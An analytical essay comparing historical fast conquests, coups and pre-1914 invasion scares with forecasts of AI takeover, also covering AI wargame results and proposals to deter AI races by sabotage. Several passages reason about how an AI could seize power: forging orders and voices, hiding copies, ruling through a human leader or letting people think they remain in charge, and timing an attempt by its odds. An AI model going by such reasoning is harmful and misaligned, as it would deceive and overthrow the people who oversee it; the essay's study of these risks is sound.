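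The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about past wars, including the Cold War books on which Payne based his game. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, they recommended nuclear threats or attacks in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical crises. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. The language would make no difference to a planner working only from the facts of the crisis. Payne replies that models given the same script behaved very differently, so the script can't have dictated their moves. That is a fair point, but different models could also have learned different habits from similar books.

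Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so it is hard to say whether the models show the generals' faults more or less than people would. An earlier US–China wargame did include national-security experts, and the models' choices could be more aggressive than theirs.

Newer models have since overtaken all the models in these war games. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. The game is cooperative, so the models did not face an opponent who was also learning. Still, a model that learns from repeated play might correct the kind of error that GPT-5.2 identified in itself and then kept making.

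Even these newer models are far from surpassing every general, so their results are more informative about the weaker AIs that might attempt a takeover first than about a superintelligence. Researchers could learn more by giving each new generation the same crises, with human players for comparison and rules under which orders arrive late and armies outrun their supplies. If newer models still identified a danger and then planned as though it were absent, greater ability would seem unlikely to correct that fault. If the fault shrank with each generation, that would be some evidence that a superhuman planner would avoid the generals' mistakes.

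## Small forces that did seize power quickly

Human planners have sometimes won as fast as they hoped. Germany beat France in just over six weeks in 1940, about the time Moltke had allowed for it in 1914, and a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca rulers. Plotters can overthrow a government in a day. A critic who cites only 1914 has chosen a plan that failed, and should also test the comparison against attackers who succeeded.

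### France in 1940

Germany won in 1940 with fewer guns and tanks than the Allies, though it had more modern aircraft. Its first plan was to attack mainly through Belgium, and the French prepared for that. In February 1940 Hitler adopted a riskier plan, based on a proposal by General Erich von Manstein. One army group would invade Belgium and the Netherlands and draw the best Allied troops north. Meanwhile, seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions would go through the Ardennes, wooded hills that the French defended lightly, cross the river Meuse and drive to the Channel behind the Allied armies.

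This plan depended on the Allies reacting by marching into Belgium, and they did. Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, even sent the army that should have been his main reserve towards the Netherlands. The Germans crossed the Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel coast, about 230 km away, on 20 May. They averaged about 33 km a day, 50% faster than Kluck's men had marched in 1914.

In 1914, Joffre had about two weeks to respond and spare corps that he could move by train. In 1940, Gamelin had one week, and he told Churchill on 16 May that he had no reserve. His headquarters near Paris had no radio, and French orders often described a front that had already moved. The French commanders did adapt, but too slowly for it to help. Marc Bloch, a historian who served as a staff officer that spring, wrote in *Strange Defeat* that they never adjusted to the speed of the war.

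The Germans were also lucky. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser describes some 40,000 vehicles jammed on a few Ardennes roads, where Allied bombers could have done severe damage. French pilots saw the columns, but their commanders did not act on the reports. Near Sedan, French troops fled on a rumour of German tanks before any had crossed the river. German generals then lost their nerve and tried to halt the tanks, but Heinz Guderian, who commanded the leading corps, evaded the orders as far as he could.

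Franz Halder, the chief of the General Staff, had written in March that he would keep to the plan even if it had only a 10 percent chance of success, because nothing else could defeat the Allies. Like Moltke, he gambled because he feared a long war. The plan's success doesn't show that its odds were good. The victory also didn't end the war, since Britain fought on and the Germans lost France four years later.

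### Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests lasted much longer. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, presented them as precedents for AI takeover in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was answering people who thought an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him for exceeding his orders, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán besieged the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a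 city hostile to the Aztecs. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and captured the capital.

Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, killed his retinue and took him prisoner. The emperor's forces nearby backed away, perhaps for fear of getting him killed. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then murdered him, allied himself with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco.

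Cortés and Pizarro improvised rather than following a timetable, and Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived. They are therefore poor examples of the kind of planning that failed in 1914. Both did rely on a decisive move, capturing a ruler whose subjects would not act without him. In Mexico that move eventually failed, and Cortés survived because he had somewhere to retreat to.

#### Disease and technology

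Kokotajlo first concluded that a small force can conquer a huge region with only slightly better technology and cunning. Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason such conquests succeeded. Smallpox from Europe had already killed Atahualpa's father and his father's heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett quoted an estimate that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years.

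Kokotajlo replied that an empire ten thousand times larger than its attackers would still be a thousand times larger after losing 90 percent of its people. Barnett thought that such a society would have less than a tenth of its former strength, because it could hardly function. This was their main disagreement, and the timing of the epidemics suggests different answers for Mexico and Peru. In Mexico, smallpox arrived after Cortés had seized the emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans, so it can't explain his early success, though it weakened the Aztec capital before the final siege. In Peru, it had already created the division that Pizarro needed. Kokotajlo once limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three history books.

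He also gave an example that did not involve an epidemic. Between 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men. But Albuquerque wanted harbours rather than empires, and one commenter quoted a military historian who says that no other ships in the region could beat Portuguese warships. The same historian put Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia, and thought that horses or steel alone would probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage.

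Kokotajlo disputes this in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and their enemies nearly wiped them out several times. His view applies to an AI only somewhat more capable than people. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the Spaniards. They also expect rival states to sabotage any such project before it succeeds, with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, whereas the Aztecs had no chance to attack Spanish shipyards.

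#### Allies and the years of fighting

By the final siege, at least 98 percent of Cortés's army was native. His small Spanish force conquered Mexico only in the sense that it ended up in charge of a very large one. Kokotajlo builds his argument on this. He calls military takeover "a diplomatic process" in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. In his AI scenario, people with AI advisers fight people without them, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers.

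This partly answers Adam Elkus's objection that an AI could not depend on people. Cortés's allies were unreliable too, and some deserted him, but he kept enough to win. They had good reason to help, since they hated paying tribute to the Aztecs and could see the Spaniards as one more power to balance against another. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled their allies as well. An AI seeking allies today would have to recruit people who know this history, although a government frightened enough of a rival might take the risk.

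The fighting also continued long after the dramatic opening. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements. Spain did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk says that the last native rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933. In both countries the conquerors initially governed through local elites and kept existing systems of tribute and forced labour. An AI trying to rule people could copy this method, but one trying to kill them would soon run out of officials willing to help.

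Spain could keep sending expeditions after some had failed. Kokotajlo estimates that between half a dozen and a dozen others wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes. If Pizarro's men had died as well, another party could have sailed, and the Inca could not have crossed the Atlantic to stop it. But an AI's data centres are in countries governed by the people it would be attacking. After a failed attempt, it could try again only if it had copies that nobody could find, or a government willing to protect it.

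### Why coups work

A coup takes less time than a conquest because the people who carry it out are already inside the state. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. They checked 14 earlier lists against news reports and counted 457 attempts, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. The success rate was 56 percent in Asia and 33 percent in Europe, which had only 12 attempts. Powell and Thyne are still updating their data. They added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warned that substantial revisions were coming.

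The figure of one-half overstates plotters' success in two ways. A coup counts as successful if its leaders hold power for seven days, which is far short of lasting control. And plots that the authorities uncover in advance don't count. Powell and Thyne excluded 167 alleged coups, most of them plots and rumours, because nobody had openly tried to take power. If all 167 had been real plots that failed, the success rate would be 36 percent. Some were surely invented, since governments fake plots to justify repression, but the authorities must also have stopped other plots that newspapers never reported.

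Singh's *Seizing Power* gives the best-known explanation of why some coups succeed, based on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the others will do, while they try to guess what he will do. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

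Suppose a garrison has 100 officers. One will rebel alone, another will join once he sees one rebel, another once he sees two, and so on up to 99. The revolt spreads to everyone. But if the officer who needed to see one rebel instead needs to see two, the revolt stops with the first man, although the garrison is almost as discontented as before. Suppose the plotters then falsely broadcast that 30 officers have joined. If the garrison believes them, everyone who was waiting for 30 or fewer joins, which makes the claim true, and the rest follow.

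Singh calls this "making a fact". It explains why plotters seize radio stations to announce that they have already won, rather than to argue that they deserve to. It also explains why coups are rarely bloody. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reports that officers do not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause, so the side that seems to be losing usually gives up.

Firepower matters less in coups than one might expect. *Power Lies Trembling*, an essay on Singh's book, describes how Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. The government helped him by broadcasting warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate, which made it look weak. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters included almost all senior members of the Soviet government and had overwhelming force around the Russian parliament. But Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had got inside, and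 his allies spread rumours that the coup was falling apart. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the assault.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates how much belief and civilians matter, partly because seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In July 1944 the officers who tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but nobody believed this once the radio announced he was alive. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station and declared victory on air. President Erdoğan responded through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. A false claim of victory works only if it is plausible and the other side cannot contradict it in time.

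An AI might do this better than any colonel, because it could forge orders and familiar voices on every channel at once. But people who knew that voices could be forged would have a reason to wait for confirmation in person, and the delay might help either side. The AI's larger problem would be persuading officers to stand aside. They can do so in a coup because they expect to keep their jobs under the next president, but few would do so for a machine that openly proposed to replace everyone. An AI would therefore do better to work through a human leader, or to let people think they were still in charge.

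A coup also captures only one country. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and an AI that had to take over each one separately, with even odds each time, would capture all nine about once in 500 attempts if the outcomes were independent. They would not be, because capturing the first state would give the AI money and weapons to use against the second, as each victory gave Cortés more allies, but it would also warn the other eight governments.

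### What a success rate measures

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that, since 1816, the side that started a war won roughly two-thirds of those with a clear result. Democracies that started wars won more than nine times in ten, and dictatorships about six times in ten. But Richard Ned Lebow found in *Why Nations Fight* (2010) that most states that started wars since 1945 failed. A state can also win a war by taking only a province, so even the higher win rates are weak evidence about the chance of conquering a whole country in six weeks.

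These rates describe attackers who chose when to act. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate then measures how much risk plotters will accept, and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. If plotters would lose as much by failing as they would gain by winning, they move when their chance of success reaches 50 percent, so about half of them succeed. If governments become harder to overthrow, there are fewer coups, but those that happen still succeed about half the time.

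For the same reason, the success rate of coups can't simply be applied to AI. An AI that would lose a quarter as much by failing as it would gain by winning should attempt a takeover at 20 percent odds of success. One that would lose nine times as much as it would gain should wait for 90 percent. Reiter and Stam explain the record of democracies in a similar way, arguing that elected leaders choose easier wars when they expect voters to punish a defeat. AIs that attacked could therefore have a high success rate even if takeover were very difficult and attempts were very rare.

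### Which scenarios resemble the successes

In the quick victories, the attackers did something their opponents did not expect, and the opponents could not organise a response in time, because their ruler was a hostage, their reserve was in the wrong country or each officer was waiting for the others. Most of the attackers also had inside help. The exception is France in 1940, where the Germans broke through without it, although French politicians who wanted an armistice then turned a military defeat into a national one.

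The main takeover scenarios have these features to very different degrees:

| Scenario | Surprise | Help from inside | Opponents unable to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's single blow | Complete | One person, who does not know the purpose | Yes, because they all die at once |
| Karnofsky's population of AIs | Partial, since people see earlier incidents | AIs already run businesses and robots | Only if people hesitate to attack the data centres |
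| Sable | People see the plague but not who caused it | Paid and deceived helpers, then nearly everyone | Yes, while nobody suspects an AI |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Complete for most people | Both governments | Yes, because they fear each other |
| An early, openly hostile AI | Lost once it attacks | Little | Slow at first, but they have time |

The race ending of *AI 2027* comes closest to the historical successes. Its AIs have trusted access, as a palace guard does, and they use the hostility between two powers much as Cortés used the hostility between Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlán. They also avoid his worst danger, a long war against people who know who their enemy is. The first step is the hardest to match from history, because the victims build the attacker, find evidence against it and decide to keep it.

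Yudkowsky's scenario has no close precedent, because no conqueror has killed every opponent in the same second. The historical cases therefore can't show whether it would work. That depends almost entirely on whether the weapon is possible. An AI that attacked openly before it had powerful allies would be in a worse position than nearly all the successful attackers, closer to that of a lieutenant who starts a coup without having spoken to any of the generals.

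### Choosing the cases

Critics of fast-takeover forecasts can cite failed attempts at quick victory, such as Germany's in 1914, its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Advocates can cite the successful conquests of France, Mexico and Peru. Franz Halder was chief of the German army's General Staff for both the victory over France in 1940 and the failure of 1941, which suggests that the planner's skill explains less of the outcome than either set of examples implies. The Soviet Union lost whole armies in the first months of the invasion but had the space and the men to form new ones.

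Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had cherry-picked his examples. He replied that three conquerors from one small region in one period could hardly be a coincidence, and that he had predicted a third example before he looked for one and found Afonso. That prediction is better evidence than three examples chosen in advance, but he was still searching for a success. A search for small expeditions that tried and failed to conquer a large state might have found many as well. Japan faced far stronger Western navies in the 1850s, copied their weapons and industry within a generation, and never became a colony.

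A fairer method is to choose the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one, before looking at the results. The class could be all coups since 1950 or all wars since 1816, but the choice affects the estimate. Someone who treats takeover as a coup starts from a success rate of about one-half, while someone who treats it as an attempt to rule the world starts from zero, because nobody has done it. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk estimated that large empires before modern times rarely grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation.

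The conquerors in these cases were all human, and an AI's differences from them could make a takeover easier or harder. Distance, language and quarrels over the succession helped to break up human empires, and copies of one AI might have little trouble with any of them. On the other hand, Pizarro could imitate Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for generations before Afonso sailed. No AI has that kind of practice at taking over a country. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for the lack of experience. These cases are no test of that, because the conquerors were all about as intelligent as the people they conquered.

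## Warnings written by defenders, before 1914 and now

The generals of 1914 wrote their plans to win a war, whereas Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote the story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* as a warning. In the story, published in February 2025, an AI called U3 escapes its developer's control, provokes a war between the United States and China, and attacks humanity with biological weapons. Clymer calls it his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. He doesn't expect AI to improve that fast or to be that hard to control. He compares himself to a mechanic checking a spacecraft before launch, whose job is to talk about what could go wrong.

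Showing that one of U3's steps would probably fail does not prove Clymer wrong, because he could agree and still want somebody to guard against that step. But he does call the story plausible, so showing that a step was impossible would be a real objection.

*AI 2027* claims more. It calls its scenario a "best guess" and says "our goal is predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that, of many possible futures, this one seemed most likely to him and his colleagues, but that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways. A footnote in *AI 2027*, quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, expresses the hope that the scenario does not happen, but the scenario is still a forecast rather than a worst case. Yudkowsky and Soares can't call their story a worst case either, because they firmly predict its ending.

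### Seven steps at 80 percent

Suppose that a takeover plan has seven steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and that the steps are independent. All seven succeed about 21 percent of the time (0.8⁷). An attacker who would lose as much by failing as it would gain by winning should leave this plan alone. The people it would attack should be alarmed, because few of them would accept a one-in-five chance of losing everything. (They face that chance only if an AI tries. If there is a 10 percent chance that one will, the overall risk is about 2 percent.)

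Steckler's argument about obstacles multiplies probabilities in this way, and the method is easy to abuse. Fourteen steps at 80 percent each give only a 4 percent chance of success. But a critic who gets fourteen steps by splitting each of the seven in half is still describing the same plan, so each half-step should have a chance of about 89 percent.

An attacker that can try three independent routes, each with a 21 percent chance of success, has about a 51 percent chance that at least one works. If the first failure exposes the attacker and stops further attempts, the chance is only 21 percent. If each failure has an even chance of exposing it, the chance is 33 percent.

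In practice, many of the steps would depend on the same thing, such as whether people trust the AI. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that people trust it, and each step then works 95 percent of the time. If they are suspicious instead, each step works half the time. Each step still has an 80 percent chance of working overall, but all seven now succeed 47 percent of the time, more than twice as often as if the steps were independent. Extra routes add less, because suspicion makes all of them likely to fail. Three routes give a 66 percent chance that at least one succeeds, whereas three independent routes at 47 percent each would give 85 percent.

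Success at one step can also make the next one harder by alerting people. If the chance of success fell by five percentage points with each step, from 80 percent at the first to 50 percent at the seventh, the whole plan would work less than 5 percent of the time.

So a scenario's critic and its author both have to say what its steps have in common, rather than just count steps against it or add routes in its favor. This also matters to a defender, because blocking a step shared by every route would stop them all.

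### Invasions that never came

Writers produced more than 400 stories of invasion between 1871 and 1914. The fashion began in Britain with *The Battle of Dorking* by George Chesney, an officer in the Royal Engineers. Its elderly narrator tells his grandchildren how a German-speaking enemy destroyed the Royal Navy with torpedoes, landed on the Sussex coast and broke a half-trained British army at Dorking, after which Britain lost its empire. Chesney wanted readers to join the Volunteers, a part-time force for home defence. He had many readers, but recruitment remained disastrous, according to Morrison's *Staging the state of exception* (2025).

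*The Invasion of 1910*, which the *Daily Mail* serialised from March 1906, reached far more people. The popular novelist William Le Queux wrote most of it with the help of Lord Roberts, a field marshal and national hero who wanted compulsory military service. The newspaper paid for the two men to tour southern and eastern England for four months to find the most likely lines of attack. The paper's owner, Alfred Harmsworth, told them that their strategy might be faultless but would be bad for circulation. He wanted the Germans to pass through every sizeable town, where people might buy the *Daily Mail*. The serial added 80,000 to the paper's sales.

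In the story, about a hundred German soldiers living unnoticed in London join other agents in wrecking railways before the main attack. A German army then lands on the east coast and occupies half of London. The British government and public have ignored every warning from Lord Roberts. The defenders suffer nearly all the friction, and Elkus complained of the same imbalance in stories of AI takeover. The British do eventually rise up, and the war ends in stalemate.

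In an earlier serial, from the 1890s, Le Queux had described a French and Russian invasion of Britain in which German troops helped the British. Britain settled its main quarrels with France in 1904, and two years later his invaders were German. He had good reason to change the enemy, but how easily he did so suggests that the story came before the evidence. Takeover forecasts should meet a stricter standard and change when forecasters learn something new about AI. *AI 2027* does fairly well by this standard, since the group behind it grades its own predictions and publishes new dates.

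One late story was much more accurate. In July 1914 Arthur Conan Doyle published "Danger!", in which a small country uses eight submarines to sink merchant ships and starve Britain into surrender. Some naval officers who commented on it in the same magazine thought it far-fetched. In 1917 the German navy tried something similar, after its chief of staff had predicted that Britain would seek peace within five months. The attempt failed, largely because the British began to sail merchant ships in convoys, but it did great damage first, so Doyle's warning was worth heeding.

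### What the officials found

British officials looked into the danger of invasion more than once. According to Hansard (1908), the record of parliamentary debates, the Admiralty at one time believed that the fleet could stop any force larger than 5,000 to 10,000 men. In Hansard (1905), the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, reports that the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised him on strategy, thought an invasion large enough to threaten Britain's independence "impossible".

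Roberts disagreed, and in November 1907 the government reopened the question. H. H. Asquith, who became prime minister during the inquiry, led it for nearly a year. Its members heard Roberts's whole case. To give his imaginary invader every advantage, they assumed that most of the regular army was abroad and that the enemy attacked without warning in peacetime. In Hansard (1909), Asquith reports their unanimous conclusion that as long as Britain ruled the sea, landing the 120,000 to 150,000 men Roberts feared was "an absolutely impracticable operation". They also concluded that if Britain lost control of the sea for good, no home army could save it, and the enemy might not even need to land.

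The inquiry still recommended a home army that could defeat 70,000 invaders. Asquith did not believe that 70,000 men would ever get through, but he wanted a margin of safety. He also wanted an enemy to know that a small force would be beaten on land. The enemy would then have to send a force too large to slip past the fleet.

This was a sensible way to use a worst case. The home army would have been useful even if it could not defeat every possible invader, because it forced any invader into an operation that the navy could see. Safeguards that limit what one copy of an AI can do might work in the same way. They might not stop a takeover by themselves, but they could force the AI to recruit more copies or more human helpers, making its preparations easier to detect.

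Balfour explained that the figure of 70,000 came from military experts, whom the committee had asked years earlier for the smallest force with which anybody might attempt a serious invasion, perhaps as a forlorn hope. That minimum became the size of attack that Britain paid to resist. Balfour had once thought that even this many could not land, but now put it "just on the margin" of possibility. A member of the House of Lords said that the committee's new view was diametrically opposed to the old one (Hansard, 1910).

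Preparing for an invasion was expensive. Sir Charles Dilke, a Liberal MP, complained that the country would be keeping 400,000 men ready for a bare possibility when it needed the money for the navy and for an army to send overseas. Another MP, Carlyon Bellairs, calculated that £1,750,000 saved on home defence would pay for a hundred destroyers, at £17,500 a year each. Destroyers could have sunk an invasion fleet and also done other work.

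When war came in 1914, Britain had a large force for home defence. *Invasion of Britain*, in the *New Zealand Herald* of 11 August, put it at about 375,000 men, not counting the army going abroad. The government still kept two of its six regular infantry divisions at home at first, partly for fear of a German landing. One reached France in late August, and the other arrived too late for the Marne. Nobody can say what it would have achieved there, but the British were short of men as they advanced into the gap between two German armies.

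### Imaginary spies

The invasion stories also helped start a spy scare. The *Daily Mail* told readers to refuse service from German waiters, and to ask for a passport if the waiter said he was Swiss. The war secretary, Richard Haldane, was sceptical, and the police had found no suspects. But he gave in to the outcry and set up an official subcommittee in 1909, according to the London Review of Books' *MI5 in the Great War*.

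James Edmonds, an army intelligence officer, had to convince the subcommittee. The Independent reports that Le Queux gave him a list of fictional cases prepared for his novel *Spies of the Kaiser*. The subcommittee's mood changed when Edmonds presented his new evidence. The government followed its recommendation and created the Secret Service Bureau, from which MI5 and MI6 descend.

Most of the spies who worried the subcommittee did not exist, according to *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau*, by the historian Christopher Andrew, on MI5's website. The bureau was useful even though the evidence that led to its creation was bad. Vernon Kell, one of its first two officers, followed some false leads and then discovered a real network working for German naval intelligence.

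This doesn't excuse the poor evidence. The bureau turned out well because Kell investigated and found real spies to replace the imaginary ones. It was also cheap, with sixteen staff, including the caretaker, when war broke out. But Morrison argues that Le Queux, Roberts and Edmonds promoted a paranoia that made it harder to improve relations with Germany, and that they helped to weaken civil liberties in Britain.

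Authors can easily get too much credit or blame for such changes. Erskine Childers implied that his 1903 novel *The Riddle of the Sands* had forced the government to strengthen its defences, but the government had already begun doing so. Le Queux's influence on the spy scare is clearer, because his inventions went directly into the evidence.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Governments that take warnings about superintelligence seriously could act against one another far more forcefully than Le Queux's readers could act against Germany, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A state would fear that a rival rushing to build superintelligence might succeed and dominate it, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. It would therefore threaten to sabotage the project.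 It could begin by secretly spoiling the training of new models and, if necessary, go on to bomb data centres. If every state expected this response, none would dare try to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in roughly this position, because sabotage is relatively easy.

Critics fear that such thinking would make war more likely. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everybody can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the dangerous event, based on a guess about what a rival's computers are doing. In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 was of this kind. They add that leaders who fear a disabling first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear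 is unjustified.

AI makes such mistakes easier. Inspectors cannot count an AI's abilities as they can count missiles, and the existing tests are often wrong. For example, one rival project in twenty might be about to produce a decisive advantage, and spies might raise the alarm about 90 percent of these dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. A government that attacked at every alarm would then attack a harmless project about two times out of three.

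Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that merely pursuing an AI breakthrough could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses by companies will not end the competition, so states should make the threat of sabotage as predictable as they can. They propose that states tell one another in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow some view of what happens inside them.

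Openness would help a good deal by reducing false alarms. In the example above, cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would make 83 percent of the alarms genuine. But openness would also show a saboteur where to strike, so a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its best project, and hidden projects are the most likely to frighten its rivals.

Other critics doubt that sabotage would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think either country might risk war if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles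 in Cuba.

A state that counted on one cyberattack to finish a rival's project would make two of the mistakes that critics find in takeover stories. It would rely on a decisive first move, and it would overlook the rival's ability to restore the lost work from copies and spread its computers over more sites. The proposal can withstand this objection if delaying the project is enough, because the attacker can strike again. But each strike gives the rival another chance to retaliate. The worst outcome would be a threat that is too weak to stop the project but alarming enough to start a war.

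### How a warning can feed a race

Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to start a war over it. A persuasive warning would change both attitudes. Leaders who accepted all of it might slow down, but those who accepted only that superintelligence was coming and would be overwhelmingly powerful might decide they had to get it first.

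Hendrycks and colleagues also recognise this danger. They think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the danger of misaligned AI was one reason to race, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seemed to assume China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead. He also assumed that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead as he hoped.

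They warn that a country in such a race might lose it, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and technology companies do much of the lobbying to the contrary in Washington. Like Harmsworth, these companies have an interest in alarm. An interested party can still be right, but someone without that interest should check the claim, as Asquith's committee checked Roberts's.

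Alarm could also affect how an AI behaves. Rendall and colleagues describe a trap in which people fear that an AI will soon gain the upper hand, while the AI expects them to shut it down. Each side then has a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Planning to shut down a dangerous AI is still sensible, but a plan to shut down every capable AI on suspicion would give even an AI that was fairly content a reason to act early.

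### When precaution is worth the cost

Rendall and colleagues argue that even someone who thinks warnings about superintelligence are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them. James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. This is a good argument for investigating the danger, but it isn't enough to decide how much to spend on it or what other risks to run.

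A precaution is justified if it prevents more expected harm than it causes. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 5 percent, and bombing a rival's data centres would cut it by a fifth, to 4 percent, but add a 2 percent risk of nuclear war. The attack would make things worse if such a war would be more than half as bad as a takeover. If the risk of takeover were 50 percent, the same attack would cut it to 40 percent, and would be justified unless the war would be at least five times as bad as a takeover. A government that mistook a 5 percent risk for a 50 percent one could therefore start a nuclear war by launching an attack that wasn't justified.

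The same mistake would do little harm if the government were only deciding whether to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for making AI safe. Some of these methods might also help a rival build more useful AI, but that risk is small compared with the risk of an air raid. Buterin's air filters are another fairly safe choice, since they would prevent ordinary disease even if no AI attacked.

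An international halt to frontier AI development falls between these cases. It would threaten nobody if all the leading countries agreed to it, but it would delay any benefits of the technology. States would also have to accept close monitoring, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Whether a halt is worth these drawbacks depends on how likely a takeover is without one and how much safer the delay would make people.

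A warning like Clymer's is enough to justify the modest measures, which require only a plausible danger. A government needs a probability it can defend to justify a halt, and even more so to justify sabotage. People who call for either are relying on a forecast, so they can't answer its critics by saying they were only describing a worst case.
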